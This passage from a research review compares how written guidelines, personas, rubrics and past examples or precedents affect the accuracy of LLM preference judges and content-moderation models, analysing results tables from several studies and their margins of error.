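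3. The model goes through the past comparisons again, this time with the persona in the prompt. Ten more attempts give ten candidate sets of examples, and the method keeps the set that best predicts the user's other choices.

For the person who wanted a quick yes about freezing rice, an invented persona might be "This user is busy and practical, and likes short answers without caveats." This is a guideline only in a loose sense, because it describes a person and the judge still has to infer which response that person would choose. On most pairs, "prefer the more concise response" would leave the judge less to infer.

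The test data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, a collection of conversations with people around the world, with an emphasis on values and controversial subjects. Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five comparisons, used a model to select questions on which tastes might differ, and then kept the pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed most. This last filter makes the test hard, which explains why a judge with neither aid does little better than chance.

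The judges were three of Meta's Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. All accuracies are percentages:

| Data | Judge | Neither | Persona | Examples | Both | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 3B | 54.23 ± 4.14 | 50.88 ± 4.14 | 53.17 ± 4.05 | 52.46 ± 4.14 | +2.6 ± 8.2 |
| Arena | 8B | 53.70 ± 4.05 | 57.39 ± 4.05 | 55.11 ± 4.05 | 57.92 ± 4.05 | −0.9 ± 8.1 |
| Arena | 70B | 56.69 ± 4.05 | 53.70 ± 4.05 | 61.97 ± 3.96 | 61.97 ± 3.96 | +3.0 ± 8.0 |
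| PRISM | 3B | 51.65 ± 1.25 | 51.12 ± 1.27 | 51.70 ± 1.25 | 51.52 ± 1.26 | +0.4 ± 2.5 |
| PRISM | 8B | 52.80 ± 1.24 | 53.66 ± 1.24 | 54.93 ± 1.24 | 53.30 ± 1.24 | −2.5 ± 2.5 |
| PRISM | 70B | 54.35 ± 1.24 | 53.84 ± 1.25 | 57.76 ± 1.25 | 56.99 ± 1.25 | −0.3 ± 2.5 |

The margins on the accuracies are 95% intervals from Ryan and colleagues. Combining these intervals as if each prompt had judged a separate sample gives the margins on *I*.

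With the 70B judge, all of the improvement came from the examples, which added 5.3 points on Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The persona lowered accuracy slightly when used alone and didn't help when combined with the examples. The +3.0 interaction on Arena therefore means only that the examples cancelled the persona's 3-point loss, not that either made the other more effective.

The 8B judge gave mixed results. On Arena, the persona was the better single aid, and adding examples to it gained another half a point, which is overlap. On PRISM, each aid helped alone, but the two together did 1.6 points worse than the examples alone. This is the clearest sign of interference in the table, and the estimate of I is right at the edge of its margin. If there were no true interaction, at least one of six independent tests would still look this strong about one time in four. Nothing helped the 3B judge much.

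#### How reliable the margins are

All the judges' accuracies on the Arena test are multiples of 1/568, so the 70B judge's interaction of +3.0 amounts to 17 verdicts. Several trained reward models in the same results have accuracies that are multiples of 1/284, with margins about 1.4 times as wide. The most likely explanation is that the test had 284 pairs and the judges saw each one in both orders. If so, the judges' margins of ±4 points are too narrow, because they treat the two verdicts on each pair as independent.

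PRISM has a similar problem because many of its comparisons share a response. Its users ranked several responses at each turn, and Ryan and colleagues turned each ranking into all possible pairs. Using the same comparisons for all four prompts has the opposite effect, making I more precise. Without the individual verdicts, we cannot tell which effect is larger.

#### What the persona conveyed

A persona can only help if it is accurate, and these were not very accurate. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. For personas written by the 70B model, GPT-4o-mini rated 56% of the true pairs as strong matches, compared with 46% or 47% of random pairs. For personas written by the smaller models, the difference between true and random pairs was not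 statistically significant.

Better instructions for writing the persona made a difference. The researchers used an automatic prompt optimizer with the 70B model to improve the prompt that asks for a persona, then gave the result to the smaller models. The 8B judge gained more from the change when it also had examples:

| Data | Persona, original prompt | Persona, improved prompt | Both, original prompt | Both, improved prompt |
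|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 57.39% | 59.15% | 57.92% | 61.62% |
| PRISM | 53.66% | 54.95% | 53.30% | 55.24% |

With the improved prompt, the 8B judge's I rises from −0.9 to +1.1 on Arena and from −2.5 to −1.8 on PRISM. On PRISM, the full prompt now narrowly beats the examples alone, so the result changes from interference to overlap. None of these shifts exceeds the noise, but they illustrate why an experiment should cross several versions of the guidelines.

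The two prompts also used different examples. The method chose those in the examples-only prompt without a persona, and those in the full prompt as the set that worked best alongside the persona. This should favour the full prompt, which makes its weak result more informative. However, the method derives the persona from the user's past choices, which also supply the examples, so some overlap was to be expected. The examples also include the model's reasoning about why the user made each choice, and that reasoning may already contain most of what the persona would add.

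Ryan and colleagues tested seven other judges, from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, but only without either aid and with the full method. The full method did better in 12 of 14 cases. Both exceptions were on Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68.1% to 66.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.3% to 66.7%. The researchers suspect that Google had tuned these models on the public Arena data. Because they didn't test these seven judges with only one aid, the results can't show whether the persona or the examples produced the gains.

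### Partial crosses from 2026

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, tested a method of their own against SynthesizeMe on the same two datasets, and their baselines include three of the four prompts. One has neither aid, one has a random selection of the user's past choices, and one is the full SynthesizeMe prompt. Nobody ran the persona alone, so I can't be calculated. The comparison does show what happens when a persona and better-chosen examples replace random ones:

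| Data | Llama judge | Neither | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 8B | 56.37 ± 2.16 | 58.53 ± 1.45 | 61.07 ± 2.01 |
| Arena | 70B | 57.02 ± 2.06 | 58.65 ± 2.10 | 63.14 ± 1.91 |
| PRISM | 8B | 52.04 ± 0.54 | 56.24 ± 0.48 | 54.70 ± 0.87 |
| PRISM | 70B | 54.02 ± 0.83 | 57.11 ± 0.76 | 58.19 ± 0.61 |

These margins are standard errors over five runs, so a 95% interval would be at least twice as wide. The full prompt beat the examples in three cases and lost to them with the 8B judge on PRISM, where Ryan and colleagues also found their clearest interference. None of the four differences reaches two standard errors. Because the method selects examples for how well they predict, a gain over random examples may have nothing to do with the persona.

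Zhang and colleagues instead write a new persona and a set of scoring criteria for each question, because the same person may want brief answers while driving and longer ones in the evening. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge on PRISM, this raised accuracy from 56.3% with neither aid to 63.9%. SynthesizeMe, which uses a fixed persona, reached 58.5%. But the new method can also use preferences that users have stated outright, so the extra accuracy may come partly from better information about the user.

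In a side experiment on 15% of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues gave o3 several kinds of written description, separately and together. A persona added 1.6 points, the user's own request for a style of answer added 1.8, and the user's ratings of how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity added 1.2. All three together added 3.8 points, less than the 4.6 points from adding up their separate gains, so the different pieces of written guidance overlapped a little. The experiment had no examples-only condition, and Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

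*EpiPersona* (2026) includes results for all four prompts, though they come from separate methods. The persona is a summary of the user's history by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The examples are five past comparisons retrieved for their relevance, and the full prompt is SynthesizeMe, which selects its own examples. An approximate I is therefore the best that these figures allow:

| Data | Judge | Neither | Persona | Examples | Both | Approximate I |
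|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | GPT-OSS-120B | 56.30% | 56.98% | 56.46% | 57.24% | +0.1 |
| PRISM | Llama 3.3 70B | 55.90% | 57.79% | 56.21% | 57.67% | −0.4 |
| Arena | GPT-OSS-120B | 64.36% | 63.04% | 62.43% | 64.89% | +3.8 |
| Arena | Llama 3.3 70B | 64.18% | 64.32% | 64.13% | 64.39% | +0.1 |

The margins of error on I are again about ±2.5 points for PRISM and ±8 for Arena. The one large value, for GPT-OSS-120B on Arena, follows the same pattern as the 70B judge in the SynthesizeMe results. Each aid alone made GPT-OSS-120B worse, and the full prompt brought it back to roughly its original performance.

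With neither aid, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.2% on Arena here and 56.7% in the experiments by Ryan and colleagues. The test set is probably the same, since *EpiPersona* repeats some of their figures for trained reward models to the second decimal. If so, the basic prompt or some other detail of the set-up made a difference of more than 7 points, which is more than either aid added in any of these experiments. Ryan and colleagues' examples raised the same judge's score only to 62.0%. Those examples may have helped partly by making up for a weak basic prompt, and a stronger prompt would have left them nothing to make up for.

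#### Examples with reasons

The largest factorial experiment of 2026 on a preference judge did not include written guidelines. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 annotators and used them to predict each annotator's other choices, with "neutral" as a third option. They varied the number of examples, the judge and the information included with each example. In one condition, the examples also included the annotator's spoken explanation, which the annotator gave afterwards while watching a replay of the session.

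An explanation like this falls between an example and a guideline because it states a criterion but ties it to one case. Adding explanations to bare verdicts raised average accuracy across four judges and all example counts from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Adding logs of where the annotator had clicked and for how long made the judges worse. Most of the benefit from adding examples came from the first four.

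As a control, the experiment also gave the judge examples from a different annotator, which lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. So in this setting the examples conveyed something about the individual annotator, beyond what an answer should look like, that a general guideline could not have supplied. The experiment did not test whether a written description of the annotator would have added to the explanations or repeated them.

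Databricks' *MemAlign* compares guidelines, examples and both, but for a model that grades single answers rather than one that judges preferences. No crossed experiment on preference judges appears to use a current frontier model. The strongest judge in a reasonably clean crossed experiment is Llama 3.3 70B, and o3 appears only in incomplete ones. A stronger judge might need less help of either kind, or it might make better use of a subtle guideline, but it is impossible to tell which from these tables.

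### How much the margins leave open

Excluding the mismatched figures from *EpiPersona*, there are nine 2×2 comparisons, three with PaLM 2 and six with Llama. The full prompt beat both single aids in only one of them, the 8B judge on Arena, by three verdicts out of 568. It tied in another. The count favors using one aid at a time, but it is slightly biased against the full prompt, which has to beat the better of two noisy scores. If all three prompts were equally accurate, the full prompt would come first in about three of the nine comparisons, and it would win one or none about one time in seven by chance.

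The intervals around I are more informative than the wins. All six intervals for PaLM 2 and PRISM lie between about −5 and +4 points, so a large bonus from combining the aids is unlikely in those settings. The Arena intervals together span −9 to +11 points, which rules out almost no effect that anyone would have predicted. All nine interactions keep their sign in log-odds, so the choice of scale makes no difference here.

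A developer who already has good examples may care more about what guidelines would add than about I. Examples alone gave a fairly clear gain in three cases: PaLM 2 on harmlessness, and the 8B and 70B judges on PRISM. Adding guidelines then changed accuracy by −0.5, −1.6 and −0.8 points respectively, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the guidelines probably didn't add more than a point or two. But one of them spelled out a task that the judge already understood, and the others were personas that barely matched their users. A rule that the judge could not have guessed, such as a company's refund policy, might add much more, but none of these experiments tested one.

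The separate gains are too small to tell from the tables whether the effects are additive or completely redundant. On harmlessness, the detailed preamble alone added 0.7 points, so the full prompt should score 72.8% if the effects add and 72.1% if the preamble is redundant once the examples are there. Detecting a difference of 0.7 points with 80% power takes about 32,000 comparisons, even if d is zero on four fifths of them. Lee and colleagues used roughly a tenth as many, but they had sampled only a tenth of a public dataset with more than 40,000 comparisons. They estimated that an AI label cost six cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, so running all four prompts on the whole dataset would have cost around $10,000 even then.

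## Experiments that compared guidelines with examples separately

Other researchers have found much larger gains, but they tested guidelines and examples only in separate prompts, so the value of I is unknown. Their experiments still help identify the kinds of judging where one clearly helps more than the other. Several concern content moderation, in which a model decides whether a post breaks the rules instead of choosing between two responses.

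### Rubrics and examples on RewardBench

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, as preference judges. The response pairs came from RewardBench, a standard test with four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. In many Chat Hard pairs, the worse response is polished but answers a slightly different question. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Its prompt included either a rubric, three, five or seven labelled examples, or neither. In another condition, called thinking mode, the judge worked without a rubric or examples but reasoned before giving its verdict.

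These are some of the results for the 4B model. The last column gives average compute as a multiple of the amount used without guidelines or examples.

| Prompt | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.11% | 60.09% | 84.19% | 77.06% | 1 |
| Three examples | 92.04% | 65.46% | 90.61% | 80.70% | 3.7 |
| Seven examples | 94.27% | 69.41% | 91.69% | 79.15% | 8.2 |
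| Rubric | 93.16% | 68.86% | 95.34% | 78.52% | 1.3 |
| Thinking mode | 96.09% | 78.78% | 87.70% | 96.08% | 1.8 |

Seven examples added an average of 4.5 points across the four categories, and the rubric added 4.9. Both made the judge slightly worse on Chat, where it was already right 95% of the time. They differed by only five verdicts out of 912 on Chat Hard. The rubric led by 54 verdicts out of 1,480 on Safety, which is probably too many to be chance.

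Thinking mode outperformed both the rubric and the examples in every category except Safety. Its largest gain, 19 points, was on Reasoning, which consists of code and math problems. On these, a judge has to work out whether a program runs or a proof holds, and it can't get that from a list of criteria or seven past verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues give no results for thinking mode with a rubric or examples, so we don't know what either would add for a judge that reasons first.

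On Safety, seven examples alone added 7.5 points and the rubric alone added 11.2. If these gains added up, a prompt with both would score 102.8%, so the interaction I would have to be negative in percentage points, however well the judge used the two together. Adding the gains in log-odds gives 97.7%, which is possible. On Chat Hard, a prompt with both would score 78.2% if the gains added up and about 69% if the rubric and the examples corrected the same verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues counted how often thinking mode and the bare prompt were right on the same pairs, but they did not publish such a count for the rubric and the examples.

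Adding examples to the rubric would probably have reduced formatting errors. The 4B model failed to give its verdict in the required format on 3.4% of Reasoning pairs with the rubric, but on only 0.05% with seven examples. Avoiding those errors might have recovered two or three points on Reasoning without teaching the judge anything about quality.

The rubric also seems to require a more capable model. On Safety, it lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%, while seven examples raised it to 58.0%. Jayarao and colleagues write that the rubric did best on Safety across model sizes, but these figures for their smallest model contradict that.

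#### Why a rubric suits safety

They think the rubric succeeded because judging safety means applying a policy. The rubrics define a good refusal as clear, brief and free of harmful detail, and penalize responses that repeat dangerous content. More reasoning doesn't help much if the judge isn't given the policy that the labels follow.

But these rubrics contained more than a policy. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate one for each subset of RewardBench, and the safety rubrics specify whether the right response is to refuse or to answer. One of them begins with the statement that "all prompts must be refused", which nearly decides the verdict when one response refuses and the other complies. In ordinary use, a judge would first have to decide whether the request was dangerous. Some of RewardBench's questions are meant to test this by mixing dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound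 dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Jayarao and colleagues had already sorted these questions by giving each kind its own rubric. The Chat Hard rubrics also contain hints, including a warning that answers may be eloquent but wrong. A single general rubric would therefore probably have done worse.

#### The computing cost of examples

Examples are expensive because the judge has to read them. For a prompt of L tokens (words or pieces of words), Jayarao and colleagues estimate the cost of reading as

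N × [(4 + 2r) × L × d² + 2d × L²]

N is the number of layers in the model, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and r describes the shape of each layer. The first term grows in proportion to the length of the prompt and dominates when prompts are short. An example is about as long as the comparison to be judged, so k examples make the prompt about k + 1 times as long. The measured ratios are close to this, at 3.7 for three examples, 5.8 for five and 8.2 for seven. A rubric of about a hundred words adds much less. The estimates list the same amount of computation for reading the prompt at all three model sizes, which can't be right, so only the ratios are informative.

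These ratios apply when the judge processes the examples again for every comparison. If the examples stay the same and come first in the prompt, a developer can store and reuse the model's processing of them, which makes them much cheaper. That doesn't work when the examples change with each case, as they do in the experiments with precedents below.

### Past decisions against community rules

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, built a judging method on the legal duty to follow earlier rulings and compared it with judging by written rules. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and the other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The method has three steps:

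1. **Retrieval.** A model converts each case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Selection.** GPT-4 Turbo reads the new case alongside one past case and its decision, and answers whether the past decision is relevant. It does this separately for each of the 15.
3. **Decision.** The most common decision among the relevant cases becomes the verdict. If there is a tie, the closest case settles it.

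The precedents are binding because the LLM never gives a verdict of its own. In the comparison condition, the same LLM read the written rules and decided for itself. For Reddit these were the community's published rules, and for toxicity they were adapted from the instructions given to the original raters. Chen and Zhang also ran both conditions with people in place of the LLM. The table shows how many points more accurate the precedents were than the rules:

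| Group whose decisions are the labels | LLM | People |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +32.9 | +16.0 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.9 | +23.3 |
| Toxicity raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +23.6 | +16.7 |
| Toxicity raters who had been targets | +20.8 | +19.1 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +10.6 | +3.3 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the two for r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents had less to clarify there because the moderators are lenient in ambiguous cases.

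On the toxicity task, the written rules were at a disadvantage. Both groups of raters had the same rules, so the judge could learn how the groups differed, and what each meant by a 3 rather than a 4, from past ratings but not from the rules. On Reddit, moderators also enforce norms that the published rules leave out. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) likewise found that LLMs with written instructions were only moderately accurate at Reddit moderation and struggled with community-specific rules beyond incivility and hate speech.

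#### Binding precedents and ordinary examples

The two conditions differed in procedure as well as in the information the LLM received. With rules, the LLM answered one prompt, while with precedents it answered 15 prompts and the method combined its answers by vote. Chen and Zhang did not test putting all 15 cases in one prompt as ordinary examples because the cases did not fit in the model's context window, though they would easily fit in a current model's.

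They did run a version of this test with people, who saw the 15 cases and then decided freely. In four of the five Reddit communities, these people were not significantly more accurate than those who had the rules. The exception was again r/AmItheAsshole, where they were 20 points more accurate. So in the other four communities, the cases produced a reliable gain only when the verdict had to follow them. The samples were only 10 to 30 comments per community, so a moderate gain from free use of the cases could easily have gone undetected.

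Voting also did better in a more recent comparison. The method in *Case as Judge* (2026) retrieves precedents and removes a comment if enough of them support removal. In tests on three Reddit communities, 87% to 90% of the comments it flagged were real violations (its precision), and it found 90% to 92% of all violations. A prompt with ordinary examples had a precision of 65% to 71% and found 67% to 70% of violations. The two methods also differ in how they describe and choose cases, so voting may not explain the whole improvement.

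#### Adding precedents to rules

None of the conditions in *Case Law Grounding* combined rules with precedents. Chen and Zhang expect the two to complement each other, because online communities already use past cases both to write rules and to argue about how the rules apply.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested the combination on Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice from a fixed list, with probabilities, instead of writing an answer. One task was to name the rule that a post had broken, if any. The models first had only the full list of rules, and then the same list with the five most similar past cases. With the cases added, Jev generally named the right rule more often. Laya was less consistent, and the cases often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from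 acceptable posts. For at least one model, then, past cases helped even when it already had the full list of rules.

Even so, this is not a 2×2 comparison. A model can't name the broken rule without a list of rules to choose from, so no prompt for this task omitted both the rules and the precedents. With precedents alone, the models chose only among the rules that appeared in the retrieved cases, which changes how hard the choice is. For other tasks in the experiment, such as detecting offensive language, Mazzoni and Failla compared a bare prompt with one that included precedents, but there were no written rules to add.

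### Rules and cases in legal theory

Legal scholars have long argued about how rules and precedents work together, and *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) applies two of their theories to AI. The first comes from the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whose best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Hart called the clear cases the rule's settled core and the uncertain ones its penumbra. Longer definitions don't remove the penumbra, because their words need interpreting too. A judge deciding a case in the penumbra has to use discretion and consider what the rule is for. The decision becomes a precedent, and as precedents accumulate, they clarify what "vehicle" means in this rule.

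Hart treats rules as the core of the law, with cases filling in their meaning. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, puts cases first. He argues that judges work mostly by analogy with earlier decisions and have little need for general principles. Two people can agree that the ambulance may enter the park even if one cares about saving lives and the other thinks an ambulance isn't the sort of vehicle the council meant. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". He worries that announcing a general principle would shut out people who accept the decision for other reasons.

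Caputo doesn't discuss accuracy, but the two theories suggest different ways for guidelines and examples to interact in a judge's prompt. If Hart is right, guidelines settle the clear comparisons and examples settle the doubtful ones, so the two would correct different verdicts and their gains should roughly add. If Sunstein is right, good examples provide most of the gain, and a guideline that summarizes them adds little. It would also matter less that bare choices come without reasons, which Buyl and colleagues see as a weakness, because labellers who disagree about principles can still agree on verdicts.

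Both theories have a problem when the model has to fill a gap. Precedents may support several rules equally well, as the egg and chicken verdicts did. Caputo (2024), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, notes that a human judge in this position turns to considerations such as justice or policy. An LLM presumably turns to whatever its training favours. A model also interprets a vague principle, such as doing what is "good for humanity", according to its training data. Adding examples to guidelines, or guidelines to examples, may therefore do little if both leave the same gap open.

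### A detailed policy and recent models

Chen and Zhang used short rules, but a longer policy can cover much of what precedents would. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this with recent models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They compared written policy with past moderation decisions, which they chose at random, as typical cases, or by similarity to the post being judged.

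The main measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R (the share of unsafe posts that the model finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On 1,000 randomly sampled posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy of about 3,000 words and 0.59 with the best choice of examples. Only 27 of these posts were unsafe. Gemini found about 18 of them with the policy, and missing one more would have lowered its F1 by about 0.02. Either the policy or the examples could therefore work better, despite the similar scores.

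The difference in speed and cost is clearer. Examples made open-weight models more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost and running time of frontier models.

When the policy gave only a short definition of each label, models flagged far too many posts. Adding rules about what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. These rules settled in advance some of the borderline cases that Hart calls the penumbra.

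### One person's standard

Written rules are harder to obtain when the standard belongs to one person. In the PERSONAJUDGE experiment, examples from a different annotator were less useful than examples from the annotator whose choices the judge had to predict. To measure this, He and colleagues scored the verdicts of a judge given one annotator's examples against the labels of other annotators who had judged the same pair.

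The results depend on the number of examples. All figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 33%, since "neutral" was a third option:

| Examples | Harmlessness, same person | Harmlessness, others | Helpfulness, same person | Helpfulness, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3 | 44.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| 2 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 51.6 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 49.6 | 45.4 | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| 8 | 50.1 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 48.3 |

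On harmlessness, a single example from the annotator worked as well as one from someone else. With eight examples, the annotator's own were 4.1 points better. We would expect this if the judge gradually learned the annotator's standard. Averaged over all conditions, 15 of the 21 annotators were better predicted using their own examples.

He and colleagues say the advantage grows in the same way on both tasks as examples are added, but their helpfulness figures don't fit that description. On helpfulness, the advantage was already 4.0 points with one example and only 4.2 with eight. Accuracy rose with more examples, but it rose almost as much when the examples came from other people. The advantage appeared for 20 of the 21 annotators, but it is hard to see how a judge could learn so much about a person from one example.

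The procedure may be part of the explanation. The judge normally decided first whether the annotator had a preference, and then which response they preferred. Two of the helpfulness annotators almost never chose "neutral", so the researchers skipped the first step for them. This gave the judge information about those two annotators that did not come from the examples, and it would have helped equally regardless of the number of examples.

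Nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from using the right person's examples. Without examples, the judges averaged 45.2% on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, on a slightly larger set of comparisons. With eight examples from other people, they scored within about a point of those averages.

Even those examples conveyed only part of the annotator's standard. Averaged over all conditions, the judges did not significantly beat a rule that always guesses the annotator's most frequent label. One reason may be that the researchers balanced the examples between "neutral" and the other labels where they could, so the judge couldn't learn how often the annotator chose each. On harmlessness, annotators chose "neutral" 44% of the time, but the judges chose it only 10% to 20% of the time. A written note that the annotator often chooses "neutral" might have corrected this easily, but nobody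 tested one.

### When each aid wins

Whether guidelines or examples work better seems to depend on how people produced the labels. If they applied a written policy, including that policy in the prompt usually works better than including examples. The rubric's lead on Safety fits this pattern, even allowing for the rubric's hints. So does the Bluesky result, where people labelled posts using the platform's own categories, and examples matched the policy only at a much higher cost.

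If the labels reflect a community's unwritten norms, past decisions may be the only record of those norms. A judge then benefits from seeing cases similar to the new one, and probably also from a procedure for basing its verdict on them. A small, fixed set of examples in a prompt provides neither, so the large gains in *Case Law Grounding* are a poor guide to how much ordinary examples would help.

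A judge also needs examples to match an individual's taste, and they need to come from that individual. The gains are smaller, around 4 points over using someone else's examples. A written description could in principle do as well, but the personas in SynthesizeMe show that it is hard to write an accurate one from a few of the person's choices.

Many organizations have both a policy and a history of decisions that interpret it. A rough way to test whether examples of those decisions would add to the policy is to give a new labeller only the policy and measure how often they match the existing labels. If they match as often as experienced labellers match each other, examples would add little. If they match much less often, the decisions contain part of the standard that the policy leaves out, and a judge that already has the policy could still gain from seeing them.

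## Studies that turned examples into written guidelines

Someone could also study past decisions and write the missing part of the standard into the policy. If the new text captured nearly everything in the decisions, a judge given that text would gain little from also seeing the decisions. Several research groups have automated this kind of writing, and their results give some idea of how much of the information in the decisions it leaves out.

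### Compressing preferences into a constitution

Bai and colleagues started from principles and used them to produce labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go the other way. They start from labelled comparisons and look for a short constitution that lets a judge reproduce the labels, which they treat as a compression problem:

choose c to maximize agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

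Here c is the constitution, p_o the original labels, and p_M(c) the labels that model M gives with c in its prompt. The constitution can have at most n principles, usually five. The method has five steps:

1. A model reads one comparison at a time, with its label, and proposes principles that might explain the choice. For the chicken question above, it might propose "select the response that gives a reason" and "select the longer response".
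2. The method groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons and answers A, B or "not applicable".
5. The method drops principles that rarely apply or don't help, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect answers, and keeps the top n.

Findeis and colleagues tested the constitutions on synthetic comparisons they generated from three known rules, and on human labels from the AlpacaEval dataset. In some tests, they also reversed the labels to imitate people whose preferences are the opposite of the model's.

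| Data | Judge | Without constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, ordinary tastes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, ordinary tastes reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |
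| AlpacaEval reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The arbitrary tastes included preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. A judge can't guess these, so the constitution helps a lot. Even though three short rules explain every label, constitutions of three principles reproduced only 75% of the labels and constitutions of five only 87%, on the same 30 comparisons the method had learned from.

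The AlpacaEval results are a fairer test because the method learned from 65 comparisons and the judge labelled 65 others. On the original labels, GPT-4o scored 4 points lower with the constitution than without it. On the reversed labels, the constitution raised its score by almost 40 points, but flipping the verdicts it gave without the constitution would have scored 72.3%, 6 points higher still. With five times as much data, the constitution still scored about 5 points lower than flipping. A handful of principles therefore seems to capture the general direction of people's preferences but lose some of the detail.

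The prompt probably accounts for part of that loss. It told the judge to choose at random when no principle applied, whereas an ordinary judge would use its own judgment. The prompts without a constitution were also worded quite differently, and the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo included a worked example in which a serious description of an eye doctor's job beats a joke.

The gain on reversed labels came from the data, since GPT-4o scored only 30.2% when it made up its own principles for each pair without seeing any labels. Reading individual comparisons was not enough to get the full gain. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the last two steps and picked principles at random from the groups, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 40.8%, a loss of about two thirds of the gain. A single comparison fits many rules, as the egg and chicken verdicts did, and testing each rule on all the comparisons shows which ones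 also fit the rest. A judge with a few examples in its prompt can't run this test, so a constitution may convey some things that a small set of examples does not.

Findeis and colleagues never put the source comparisons in the judge's prompt, either alone or with the constitution. Their results therefore show what the constitution adds to a bare prompt, but not what adding the comparisons would change.

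### One constitution, different verdicts

When principles conflict, as they did on the rice question, something outside the list has to resolve the conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) call this the executor in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They used six models to extract principles from each of three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), then applied the same 30 principles with different executors. One was an LLM judge that read the principles and picked a response. Another was a majority vote, in which a model decided which response each principle favored, if either, and the response favored by more principles won.

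The judge and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of test comparisons. The judge was right 64.5% of the time and the vote 60.7%. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so one of them must be right whenever they disagree. These figures imply that only the judge was right on about 15 of every 100 comparisons, and only the vote on about 11. Examples that settled every disagreement correctly would therefore add about 11 percentage points to the judge's accuracy. Real examples would add less, partly because some of the human labels are themselves close to arbitrary.

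Clifford and colleagues then refined the principles with a method called ICAI+, which discards weak candidates early. For a middling principle, it shows a model some comparisons where the principle succeeds and some where it fails, then prompts the model to write a better version. The refined principles often contain exceptions. One calls for concrete details except when the user wants brevity, an exception similar to the one in the chicken example.

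Refinement raised agreement between the judge and the vote to 78.4%, mostly because the vote improved. The judge's accuracy rose by only one point, to 65.5%, a change within the margin of error. By the same calculation as before, resolving every disagreement correctly would still add about 10 points. More careful wording made the judge and the vote agree more often but did little to help the judge identify wrong verdicts.

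Models also differ in how they apply the same principle. When two models both judged an original principle relevant to a comparison, they agreed on which response it favored 72.2% of the time, or 73.0% for refined principles. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time on repeated runs. So most of the disagreement between models could be variation between runs, which averaging over repeated runs might reduce without any examples. The remaining gap of about 8 points reflects differences in interpretation, which examples could plausibly narrow. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, contributes a good deal to this gap. Without it, average agreement on the original principles is about 75%.

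#### Learning how to combine principles

Clifford and colleagues also used the labelled comparisons to learn how to combine the principles. They trained decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of questions such as "does principle 4 favor A?", on 520 to 800 comparisons per dataset. Single trees did worse than the majority vote. One reason is that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles, or 16,384 for 29 principles. Large collections of trees avoid this problem but only matched the vote, scoring 61.3% with the original principles and 64.6% with the refined ones.

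This is a limited way of adding the examples back to the rules, and it gained almost nothing over counting votes. But the trees' only input was which response each principle favored, so they couldn't learn from anything in a comparison that the principles left out. Examples in a judge's prompt might help most by supplying that missing information. Clifford and colleagues did not test a judge that had both the principles and the source comparisons.

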